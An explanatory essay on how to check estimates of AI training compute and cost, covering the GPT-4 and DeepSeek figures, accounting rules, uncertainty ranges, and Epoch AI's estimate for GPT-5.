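The difference between $40 million and $800 million is entirely one of definition, since both figures come from the same study and the same cluster of chips. A checker can reproduce them approximately. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. The study multiplies chip prices by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for networking, which gives about $30,600 per chip, or $766 million for 25,000 chips. It assumes that hardware loses 28 percent of its value each year, so two years after the A100's release, when GPT-4's training reportedly began, each chip and its share of the equipment would have been worth about $16,100. The amortized cost is then

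value per chip at the start × GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss that applies over a period much shorter than a year. Running 25,000 chips for 95 days takes 57 million GPU-hours, so the result is $34 million. Energy and a slightly different start date could account for most of the gap to $40 million.

The 0.32 is easy to get wrong. Cottier and colleagues state the depreciation as 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, which has to be multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10 to get 0.32. The revised version of their paper shows this conversion, but the formula in the first version has an undefined "depreciation factor", and someone who enters 0.14 there gets $21 million.

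A difference in definition also explains why the rental estimates are higher than $40 million. Over 57 million GPU-hours, $78 million is about $1.37 an hour, compared with $0.70 for the amortized cost. The rental price is higher because it has to cover the cloud provider's buildings, staff and profit. The $78 million and $63 million estimates are both rental costs for the same run, and they differ because the analysts disagreed about the price or the number of hours. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which supplied the chips, would settle that disagreement, but not whether rental or amortized cost is the "real" one, which is a question of definition that no document could answer.

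The half-billion figure combines the purchase of hardware with operating costs during development, because the analyst wanted to know how much money a company needs to produce a frontier model. Part of the evidence was a leaked figure of $416 million for OpenAI's 2022 expenses on computing and data. This was the company's projection, although the analyst also describes it as money spent. A rough check started from the same inputs as above, 25,000 chips at $15,000 each, and assumed that chips make up 70 percent of a cluster's cost, which gives about $540 million for the hardware. Cottier and colleagues' factors imply a chip share of only 49 percent. The estimate with the broader definition is therefore lower, because the two hardware figures rely on different evidence about server and networking prices.

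One reader objected that OpenAI could keep using the chips after training GPT-4, so counting their full purchase price overstates the model's cost. The analyst replied that depreciation is hard to calculate when the market changes so fast, and that the chips' resale value depends on whether AI becomes profitable. Both have a point, because the purchase price shows how much capital a new competitor would have to raise, while the amortized cost is better for judging whether a model earned back its training cost.

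Altman certainly had access to the accounts, but his figure of "more than $100 million" fits several definitions of cost, so it can't be used to choose between these figures. Cottier and colleagues estimate $90 million for hardware over GPT-4's whole development, and hardware makes up 47 to 64 percent of the total in the four models they studied. That implies a development cost of roughly $140 million to $190 million, including staff and energy. If Altman instead meant the rental cost of the final run, OpenAI would have paid at least $1.75 per GPU-hour, which is also possible. Stanford HAI reports his figure as the "training cost" of GPT-4, which readers are likely to take to mean the cost of the final run.

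### How fast training costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues' main result is that the amortized cost of hardware and energy for final training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They started with 796 models in Epoch AI's database and kept the 276 that had a compute estimate and appeared between October 2015 and the end of 2023. From these they selected the 45 that were among the ten most compute-intensive models when released. They priced each final run using 142 historical hardware prices, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against release date.

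The growth rate is much more reliable than the individual costs. Cottier and colleagues consider their estimates accurate only to within a factor of 3 to 4 for models trained on GPUs, and a factor of 5 for those trained on Google's own chips, which Google has never sold. An error that changes every model's cost by the same factor, such as too low a multiplier for networking, doesn't affect the growth rate. Estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.6 times a year.

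A citation of this study should say which version it refers to. In their 2025 revision, Cottier and colleagues use 41 models and report the same growth rate with an interval of 2.0 to 2.9. This is a 90 percent interval, which would be narrower than a 95 percent one even with identical data, so the narrower range may not reflect a more precise estimate. They say they exclude fine-tuned versions of models listed separately, which may be why there are fewer models. Epoch AI's web summary still has the older numbers. The revision gives the growth rate without Google's chips as 2.9 in the text and 3.0 in a table, probably because someone updated only one of them.

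The researchers project from the growth rate that the most expensive publicly announced model will cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. GPT-4 came out 3.8 years before then, in March 2023, and $40 million × 2.4^3.8 is $1.1 billion. The ends of the growth rate's 95 percent interval give $560 million and $2.9 billion. These are all amortized costs, whereas Infobae's $500 million to $1 billion for GPT-6 Astra is a rental cost, so it can't be compared with the projection directly. If rental still costs twice as much as amortized hardware, Infobae's range corresponds to an amortized cost of $250 million to $500 million.

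### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million covers

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 along with a paper that gives both the GPU-hours and the price:

2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour = $5,576,000

DeepSeek calculated its $5.576 million figure by multiplying the chip hours it reported by a rental price it assumed. The company owned the cluster, so the figure is an estimate of what renting the same chips would have cost, rather than an amount anyone paid. According to DeepSeek's paper, it includes "only the official training" and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes the cost of staff and of buying the hardware.

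Buying the hardware would have cost much more. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which tabulates the published training details of open models, lists 2,048 H800 chips for DeepSeek-V3. At about $24,000 each, a 2023 estimate of the H100's price, the chips would cost $49 million. Applying Cottier and colleagues' average factors for servers and networking brings the cluster to about $100 million. A company that owned such a cluster could still truthfully report a cost of $5.576 million for one run.

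Writers soon repeated DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure without its exclusions. Willison, a programmer and widely read blogger, concluded that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model "for less than $6 million!" InfoQ (2025), a news site for software developers, repeated his summary of the costs. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, compares the $5.6 million with $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, without saying what either figure includes. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares $5–6 million with about $100 million for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the one Altman was asked about. The paper also attributes DeepSeek's GPU-hours to the version of V3 released in March 2025, although the company had published them three months earlier.

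The source of a cost figure can also be misreported. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, includes an automated fact-checker. One report it examined listed "2,788M" GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, which would cost $5.6 billion at $2 an hour. The checker correctly rejected this as a thousandfold error, but its verdict also wrongly described the $5.6 million cost figure as a community estimate missing from DeepSeek's paper, and the human reviewer approved the verdict.

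Critics objected more to how people used the figure than to the figure itself. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* argued that "the cited numbers are not yet true", then added a correction saying that this referred mainly to the public reaction, since DeepSeek had stated what the figure excluded. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that others doubted the GPU-hours but doesn't discuss their reasons.

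The doubt about the hours can be tested. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek reports training it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At the H800's 16-bit peak, 2.788 million GPU-hours would produce 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chips achieved about a third of that peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit format, and the chips achieved about 17 percent of the 8-bit peak, which is low but believable for chips with slow connections. If DeepSeek had needed five times as many hours, the chips would have achieved less than 7 percent of the 16-bit peak, which is hard to believe of a team known for its efficient software. Anyone can count the parameters, because the model is public, but the token count comes only from DeepSeek, and a company that wanted to hide hours could have understated both the hours and the tokens.

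*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a similar check and gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million. The hours are within about 10 percent of DeepSeek's, but the cost is about half, mainly because these figures imply a price of $1.16 per GPU-hour instead of $2. The check is partly independent because it estimates the amount of training data from a rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, instead of using DeepSeek's number. But it applies the rule to all 671 billion parameters, and the rule comes from models in which every parameter is active. Applying it to only the 37 billion active parameters would have given 0.74 trillion tokens, so the close match in GPU-hours may be luck.

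The fairest comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta also published the GPU-hours for the final model's training and used nearly the same chip. Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. It also has 11 times as many active parameters and used a similar amount of data, which explains nearly all of the gap. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama would have cost $62 million. DeepSeek's saving over Meta was therefore real and did not come from leaving out costs that Meta counted. A comparison with Altman's "more than $100 million" can't support the same conclusion, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what he included.

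### The $294,000 figure for R1

In September 2025 DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* that put the cost of training R1, its reasoning model, at $294,000, equivalent to 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour. The figure covers only the additional training that turned V3's base model into R1. It excludes the cost of the base model, research, staff and hardware purchases. Adding the $5.576 million for V3 gives $5.87 million, about 20 times the published figure, but this total still includes only the rental value of the successful runs.

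*Buy versus Build an LLM* has a similar figure for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese reasoning model. It lists $0.53 million in the same column as DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million, but marks the MiniMax figure as covering only the reinforcement learning stage. Someone who compared only the dollar amounts would miss that MiniMax had also trained the underlying model on a further 7.5 trillion tokens. The table gives about 258,048 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning stage, which is exactly 512 chips × 21 days × 24 hours, so somebody evidently calculated the number from "three weeks" rather than measuring it.

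DeepSeek and MiniMax stated which stages their costs covered, unlike the anonymous source of the $4.6 million figure for Kimi K2 Thinking. Publishing GPU-hours is even more helpful because readers can apply their own hourly price. For gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the same table lists 2.1 million H100 hours and no cost. At $2 an hour, renting the chips would cost $4.2 million.

### Rules for what to count

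Narrow figures can be a problem for regulation. If a law applies only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute, developers have a reason to count as little as possible. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven rules to prevent this:

1. Count everything the developer spent on technical work leading to the final system, including work that didn't directly feed into it.
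2. Leave out the cost of open resources that already existed, possibly except those the developer itself released shortly before.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemized report that auditors can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, and let either one trigger the requirements.
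7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The sixth rule exists because a developer can spend a lot of money on data without using any compute, by paying people to write it. Generating the data with a model costs little but uses a lot of compute.

The first rule mainly addresses distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. If the developer counts only the second model, the total leaves out the teacher's cost. Casper and colleagues criticize guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for allowing this. They agree with the European Commission's draft guidelines that developers should include the teacher.

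DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from the outputs of an R1 model. If that teacher cost about as much as the $294,000 DeepSeek published for R1, including it would raise V3's cost by about 5 percent. DeepSeek used an internal version of R1, whose cost it has not published separately. These figures don't support the claim that leaving out R1 makes the project look far cheaper than it was. Leaving out the teacher could still matter a lot for another developer's figure, because a teacher can be much bigger than the model that learns from it. For DeepSeek, research and experiments were probably a much larger omission.

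Casper and colleagues' definition of development excludes human labor, operations and hardware purchases, even though the first rule says to count everything. Cottier and colleagues' development costs include staff, who account for up to half of the total. Two figures for "full development cost" can therefore differ by almost a factor of 2 even if both are correct, so the checker still has to ask what each one includes.

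The main objection to fuller accounting is that it takes more work and is harder to verify. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their rules could burden companies and expose sensitive information. They also accept that some costs are hard to assign to a single model, such as basic research that later helps several. Cottier and colleagues' experience supports the objection. They estimated development costs for only four models because the work took so long, and they had to assume that a typical contributor spent between 5 and 80 percent of their time on the model. They don't yet recommend the method as a default.

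Cost figures that cover more than the final training run are the hardest for outsiders to check. Outsiders could test DeepSeek's GPU-hours against a public model, but failed experiments can't be seen in the released model. The best records of such spending have come from companies selling shares to the public, according to Denain and Wu, but those records cover a whole company rather than one model. A regulator can demand more. If the itemized report in the fifth rule listed the final run separately, an auditor could check that cost against the chips and the model, and would know which of the remaining costs depend on the company's own records.

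## Testing the assumptions and the stated uncertainty

A compute or cost figure can have well-traced sources and correct arithmetic and still be far off, because some of its inputs are guesses. A checker can't look those values up, but can find out how much the result depends on them and whether the uncertainty the analyst states is wide enough. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every assumption in the claim table, including the unstated ones. Add any sourced statement whose origin is doubtful, since a leaked chip count needs a range as much as a guessed one does.
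2. Find a defensible range for each and write down where the range comes from.
3. Move one input at a time to each end of its range, leave the others alone, and recalculate.
4. Rank the inputs by how far they moved the result.
5. Combine the ranges into one for the result and compare it with the uncertainty the analyst states.

### Finding a defensible range

The best ranges come from measurements of the same quantity in similar training runs. All the ranges in one estimate should also use the same confidence level. A common choice is 90 percent, which means the analyst expects one in ten true values to fall outside its range.

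A range can be centered on the wrong value as well as having the wrong width. Estimates of training energy often multiply running time by the manufacturer's rated maximum power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared that assumption with measurements on eight-chip H100 servers, each rated at 10.2 kilowatts. Even during demanding training, the servers drew on average no more than 76 percent of their rated power. At that level, an analyst who assumes the full rating overestimates the energy by about a third, and a range of 10 percent either side of the rating doesn't contain the true value. In the paper's tests, estimates from rated power were off by 27 to 37 percent, compared with about 11 percent for a model fitted to the measurements.

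### Combining error factors

Suppose an analyst estimates that a developer used 50,000 H100 chips for 80 days in 16-bit format at 39 percent utilization. (The run is invented.) The hardware formula gives

50,000 × 80 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.39 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The analyst trusts the chip count to within a factor of 1.3 and the duration to within a factor of 1.2. Utilization also gets a factor of 1.3, because 39 percent is the geometric middle of the usual 30 to 50 percent. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

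| Input | Range | Error factor | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 38,500 to 65,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Utilization | 30 to 51 percent | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Days | 67 to 96 | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

If the three errors are independent, they will usually cancel in part. Because the inputs multiply, the calculation uses the logarithms of the error factors. The checker squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

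√(ln(1.3)² + ln(1.2)² + ln(1.3)²) ≈ 0.41

The combined factor is e^0.41, or about 1.5, so the estimate runs from 0.9 to 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all the errors point the same way, the factors simply multiply:

1.3 × 1.2 × 1.3 ≈ 2.0

Combining the extremes of all three inputs widens the estimate to between 0.7 and 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This range is too wide if the inputs are independent. If each has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the top of its range, all three will do so only once in 8,000 cases.

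However, errors often have a common cause. A leaker who wants to impress people may exaggerate both the number of chips and the number of days, which brings the combined factor closer to 2.0. But if someone calculated the duration by dividing a known number of GPU-hours by a guessed number of chips, guessing too many chips makes the duration too short. The two errors then largely cancel, and the combined factor falls to about 1.3. For each pair of inputs, the checker should ask whether one mistake could have affected both. If the answer is unclear, it is best to report both 1.5 and 2.0.

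The ranking shows that research on utilization would help more than research on duration. Learning the exact duration would reduce the combined factor from 1.51 to 1.45, while learning the exact utilization would reduce it to 1.38. The choice of range matters even more. With the range of 20 to 60 percent that Erben and colleagues give for utilization, the combined factor would be 1.9 instead of 1.5.

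Some assumptions have a few distinct options rather than a range. The developer in this example used either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic (or a known mixture), and the 8-bit format would double the peak speed. The clearest approach is to calculate the estimate once for each format and show both results.

### When a simulation is needed

In a Monte Carlo simulation, software picks a random value for every input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90 percent of the results is the 90 percent range. For a product of independent inputs like the one above, this gives almost the same answer as the square-root formula, so the simulation isn't worth running.

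A simulation is useful when the formula mixes sums with products, for instance if post-training added between 1 and 100 percent to pre-training compute. It also helps when ranges are lopsided or when inputs depend on each other in complicated ways. It can't correct ranges that somebody made up, and it leaves out shared errors unless the analyst includes them.

*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with made-up error ranges. It estimates the greenhouse gas emissions from training 5,227 popular Hugging Face models by multiplying each model's training compute by one factor for the hardware and data center and another for the local electricity grid. To find which input caused the most uncertainty, the paper assumed errors of 30 percent for compute, 20 percent for hardware and 10 percent for the grid, then ran a simulation with 1,000 random samples for each. Compute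 accounted for 66 percent of the variance, hardware for 27 percent and the grid for 7 percent, the same order as the assumed errors.

These shares follow almost entirely from the assumed errors of 30, 20 and 10 percent. The squares of those numbers are 900, 400 and 100, which are 64, 29 and 7 percent of their sum. Elsewhere, the paper lists typical errors for models whose compute is known, with midpoints of 10 percent for compute, 15 percent for the grid and 7.5 to 17.5 percent for three hardware inputs. With those errors, the hardware inputs together would account for about 64 percent of the variance and compute for 11 percent. The simulation therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that compute is the main source of uncertainty.

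### An assumption that was wrong by a factor of 19

A simulation also varies only the inputs someone thought to list. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the emissions of a neural architecture search, in which software trains many candidate designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used the search to improve on the original Transformer, and had published its length, 979 million training steps, but not its energy use.

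Strubell and colleagues filled the gap with the larger of the two original Transformer models, which took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on a machine with eight P100 chips:

979 million ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours ≈ 274,000 hours

They multiplied this by the machine's measured power, then by a global average for data center overhead and a US average for emissions per unit of electricity. The result was 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. News reports often repeated the comparison as though it described training an ordinary language model.

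Two years later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) corrected the estimate in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Most of them worked at Google, and they included the people who had run the search. They put the search's actual emissions at 3.2 tons, so the earlier estimate was 88 times too high for that run.

The gap is the product of two factors. The first, about 19, arose because the search trained small stand-ins for the full-size model, so each step took far less computation than Strubell and colleagues assumed. The second, nearly 5, arose because Google used its own more efficient chips in a data center with less overhead than average.

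The factor of 19 is an error under any definition. Whether the factor of 5 is also an error depends on the question. A figure for typical hardware in a typical data center is a reasonable estimate of what the search would emit if another laboratory repeated it, but it is the wrong figure for what Google's run emitted.

An ordinary sensitivity test would not have revealed the larger error, because varying the power by 30 percent and the grid by 10 percent changes the result by far less than a factor of 19. A second calculation could have revealed it. Strubell and colleagues also estimated the search at 32,623 hours on a single core of one of Google's chips. Their GPU estimate comes to 2.2 million chip-hours, 67 times as many, which is far more than the difference in speed between the chips can explain.

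In fairness to Strubell and colleagues, they had only the published information, and only Google could supply the missing facts. They showed their inputs and steps so that someone with better information could correct them. They also recommended that researchers report training time, which would have made the guess less necessary. Strubell later co-authored the H100 power measurements, which helped replace another common assumption with data. In that paper, Newkirk and colleagues point out that rigorous energy estimates often depend on power data that companies keep private.

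### Epoch AI's bands and the Commission's tolerance

Many published estimates come with a standard label instead of a range worked out for the individual case. Epoch AI uses three labels, each of which stands for a 90 percent range:

| Label | Error factor | When Epoch AI assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reported the value, or it follows from reported details with at most a small assumption, such as utilization |
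| Likely | 10 | Further details are ambiguous, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31 | Almost everything depends on credible ranges for unreported inputs, such as training time and hardware |

The invented run above would probably be rated Speculative under these rules, even though the combined uncertainty in its inputs is only a factor of 1.5 to 2.0. The broader label is partly justified because the calculated factor covers only the errors the analyst considered, and the label also allows for mistakes like the one about the architecture search.

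The label covers parameter count and dataset size as well as training compute, and it describes whichever recorded value is most uncertain. A model with well-documented compute can therefore be labelled Speculative because its recorded dataset size is doubtful. Deleting that dataset size could improve the label without adding any evidence. Anyone who needs the uncertainty of the compute figure alone will need to estimate it separately.

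The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models set a much narrower tolerance for developers' own figures. Providers may choose any method, as long as the result is, in their best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate. They must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A provider that reports 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore saying the true value is probably between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10²⁵, though the guidelines don't specify how probable it has to be. An earlier consultation draft (European Commission, 2025) presumed that approximations were valid if they changed the result by less than 5 percent, and its section on estimating compute didn't include the 30 percent margin.

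A margin of 30 percent is reasonable for a company with its own usage records, but it leaves little room for guesses. A provider that assumed 39 percent utilization when the truth was 50 percent would use up nearly all of the margin. The Commission's own example could fall outside it. For an image model trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips, the guidelines give about 10²³ FLOP, based on an assumed utilization of 50 percent. The draft gives 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP for what appears to be the same model, based on a utilization of 56 percent taken from a language model. If the true utilization was 30 percent, the figure in the guidelines would have to be 40 percent lower.

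The margin doesn't cover differences in definition either. The final guidelines let providers leave out the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, so a total calculated under them can be far below one calculated under the rules of Casper and colleagues.

### The total in *Hugging Carbon*

Wang and colleagues sort models into three tiers by how much their developers disclosed. Tier 1 models have details such as hardware and GPU-hours, Tier 2 models have known training compute but lack details of the hardware or running time, and Tier 3 models have a parameter count at most. The paper assigns these tiers errors of 10, 55 and 120 percent. The table compares them with the other standards by showing what each implies for an estimate of 100:

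| Standard | Stated tolerance | Implied range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Confident | Factor of 3 | 33 to 300 |
| Epoch AI, Likely | Factor of 10 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Epoch AI, Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3 to 3,100 |
| European Commission | 30 percent | 70 to 130 |
| *Hugging Carbon*, Tier 1 | 10 percent | 90 to 110 |
| *Hugging Carbon*, Tier 2 | 55 percent | 45 to 155 |
| *Hugging Carbon*, Tier 3 | 120 percent | Below 0 to 220 |

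Emissions can't be negative, so error factors suit large uncertainties better than percentages do, as the last row shows. The paper also doesn't state a probability for each tier's error range, and one of its tests suggests that the ranges are much narrower than 90 percent ranges would be. Wang and colleagues took well-documented models, hid the details that a Tier 2 or Tier 3 model would lack, and estimated the emissions again. For Tier 2, the median error was 57 percent, so about half of the estimates missed by more than the assumed 55 percent. A range containing 90 percent of the estimates would have to allow errors of 120 percent.

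The paper's main text describes that last result as estimates that "differ by no more than" about 1.2 times. But an error of 120 percent means an estimate can be 2.2 times the true value. The test was also easier than the real task because it left the GPU family visible. The researchers often have to guess the GPU family for real Tier 2 models.

To get the uncertainty of the total, Wang and colleagues weight the three errors by each tier's share of emissions, which are 33, 60 and 7 percent. They state a result of about 40 percent, or 24,000 tons on a total of 60,000. The weighted average is higher:

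0.33 × 10 + 0.60 × 55 + 0.07 × 120 = 3.3 + 33 + 8.4 = 44.7 percent

Rounding may explain the difference, because the paper's rule is to give uncertainties to one significant digit, which turns 44.7% into 40%. If so, the percentage was rounded too early. The unrounded percentage gives 26,800 tons, which would round to 30,000.

A weighted average also assumes that the errors are perfectly correlated, so that if one tier is too high, the others are too high by a corresponding amount. If the tiers' errors were independent, they would combine as squares:

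√(3.3² + 33² + 8.4²) ≈ 34 percent

The stated 40 percent would be correct if the correlation between each pair of tiers were about 0.5, but the paper doesn't claim this.

Whether errors are independent also matters within each tier. The 55 percent is the error for a single model, and Tier 2 contains about 2,600 repositories. If their errors were independent and their emissions equal, the error in the tier's total would be only about 1 percent. But a few large models produce much of the emissions, so less of the error would cancel. More importantly, the method applies the same assumptions to thousands of models, including one value for data center overhead and the A100 as the default chip. An error in any of these would shift many estimates in the same direction. Strong correlation is therefore the safer assumption, and 45 percent is easier to defend than 34 or 40.

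### Publishing a guess or leaving a blank

When the range is very wide, publishers have to decide whether to give a value at all. Epoch AI publishes speculative values with a label. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*, which documents the data behind a set of GPU cluster charts, is stricter and says that "none is invented" if no primary source disclosed a GPU count.

The best argument for publishing rough estimates is that the companies that disclose least include those that train the largest models, so a trend calculated without them is likely to be too low. Readers who find a blank may also use a worse number from somewhere else. A rough value is often good enough. For example, if a speculative estimate is 10²⁷ FLOP, even the bottom of its range, 3 × 10²⁵, is above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Leaving a model out of a sum counts it as zero, which is certainly wrong. Tier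 3 contains about half of the repositories in *Hugging Carbon* but only 7 percent of the estimated emissions, so errors in the crude values for those models have little effect on the total.

Unknown values are better left blank, on this view, because people repeat numbers without their labels, as they did with the supposed sizes of ChatGPT and GPT-4o mini. Filled-in values can also distort later research. When *Hugging Carbon*'s software can't calculate a model's compute, it enters the average for that category of model. This is harmless in a total, but in a study of differences between models, many would look typical only because their compute was unknown. Leaving the value blank avoids this and shows which developers have disclosed nothing.

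Publishing a limit is often better than either. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the State of AI Report lists "at least 131,000" GPUs, because Oracle said it had delivered that many there in one quarter. The entry describes the number as a floor. (The same page also uses "best-available estimates" for some large companies, so its practice is less strict than its rule sounds.)

The entry for a single model should usually be a range without a middle value, because a single number is easier to repeat as established fact. If the only evidence is that the model resembles others, the entry should be left blank. To calculate a total across models, the analyst should fill the blanks with estimates, mark them as such, and state how much of the total comes from them.

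## Recording what evidence would change the assessment

Even a well-tested estimate can go out of date. The developer might publish a token count, a former employee might describe the cluster, or a reader might find an error. The last step in checking an estimate is therefore to write change conditions, which are observations that would change the assessment, each with the direction and rough size of the change. Writing them before the evidence arrives makes it harder to explain the evidence away later, and helps other people know what to look for.

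### The five parts of a change condition

The operation count for GPT-4 used 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, which came to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A useful change condition for it would be:

- Observation: GPT-4's pre-training used more than 26 trillion tokens.
- Who could supply it: OpenAI, or a named person who worked on the run.
- Claim it bears on: the leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens.
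- Change: the estimate at least doubles, to more than 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Review date: December 1, 2027.

The statement "new information could change this estimate" is uninformative because it is true of every estimate. Someone who wrote it could accept or dismiss any later evidence without contradicting it.

If the claim table is complete, it is easy to redo the calculation with the new value and see how much the estimate changes. The new value can also cast doubt on other rows. For example, a count of 26 trillion tokens would imply 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. To perform that many in 95 days, 25,000 A100s would need a utilization of about 68 percent, far above the usual range, so the count would also be a reason to doubt the leaked number of chips or days.

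It helps to list both the evidence that would raise the estimate and the evidence that would lower it. For GPT-4, a count below 6 trillion training tokens would bring the estimate under 10²⁵ FLOP. An author who expects the evidence, on balance, to raise the estimate should raise it now, because it is already too low.

### Evidence that should change nothing

The likelihood ratio used to update odds is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

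Take the claim that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and suppose a checker starts at odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent. In GPT-5's system card, the document that describes a model's training and safety tests, OpenAI says that it trained its reasoning models with reinforcement learning. It would almost certainly have written that whether the training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP or ten times as much:

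3 × 0.99 / 0.99 = 3

The statement is true, relevant to the subject and from the best possible source, but it should not move the estimate at all. Now suppose an OpenAI engineer said that reinforcement learning took more compute than pre-training. If the checker thinks that such a remark had a 10 percent chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false, the odds become

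3 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.75

which is a probability of 43 percent. (Both percentages are invented, and in practice they will be rough.)

The usual mistake is to ask only whether the evidence fits the favored claim. For example, after Google released Gemini 3, The Information reported that OpenAI had recently struggled with pre-training. That report fits a small pre-training run for GPT-5, but it fits a huge, disappointing one nearly as well, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

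### When a conclusion is fragile

How much it matters that new evidence could change an estimate depends on what people conclude from the estimate. Suppose a model's estimated training compute is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and we want to know whether it exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act. The answer depends on the estimate's 90 percent range, which extends by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way, depending on Epoch AI's label.

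The calculation assumes a log-normal error, which means that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve centered on the logarithm of the estimate. The true value is then as likely to be more than twice the estimate as less than half of it. On a bell curve, 90 percent of values are within 1.645 standard deviations of the center, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

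The number of standard deviations between the estimate and the threshold is

z = ln(estimate / threshold) / σ

For a factor of 3, σ is 1.099 / 1.645 = 0.67, and z is ln(2) / 0.67 = 1.04. A normal distribution table, or the NORM.S.DIST function in a spreadsheet, converts 1.04 into a probability of 85 percent.

| Error factor (90% range) | σ | z | Probability of being above 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
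| 3 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 85% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 31 | 2.09 | 0.33 | 63% |

The estimate is double the threshold in every row, but with the widest range the model is only somewhat more likely than not to be above the threshold. To be 95 percent sure that it is, an analyst needs an estimate of at least the threshold multiplied by the error factor, which is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a factor of 3 and 10²⁶ FLOP for a factor of 10.

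An estimate can support one conclusion much better than another. With an error factor of 10, an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP makes it 98 percent likely that the true value is above 10²⁴ FLOP. The conclusion that it is above 10²⁵ FLOP is fragile because halving the estimate would reverse it. Conditions that could halve the estimate therefore belong at the top of the list, and those that would change it by only 10 percent can be left out.

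Some models on Epoch AI's list of those above 10²⁵ FLOP are much closer to the threshold. Mistral Large, estimated at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, has a 56 percent chance of being above it if the error factor is 3 and a 53 percent chance if the factor is 10. A model estimated at half the threshold has a 31 percent chance of being above it if the factor is 10. The list's total of 33 models is based on central estimates and best guesses, so the true number could easily be different.

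Whether 69 percent is enough is a legal question, and Erben and colleagues say that regulators still need to clarify what counts as "reasonable certainty" that a model exceeds the threshold. The threshold can also change, because the Act provides for updates as technology develops. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would probably require raising it above 10²⁵. If the EU raised it to 10²⁶, the chance that the example model exceeds it would fall from 69 percent to about one in eight, even with no new evidence about the model. The record should therefore list a change in the threshold as a separate condition.

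### Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT had used more than the one before it. This claim covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thought that the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

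Epoch AI bases its argument on the returns to post-training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With competitors such as Anthropic ahead in coding, OpenAI didn't have time to run the experiments and gather the training data needed to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI therefore thinks OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

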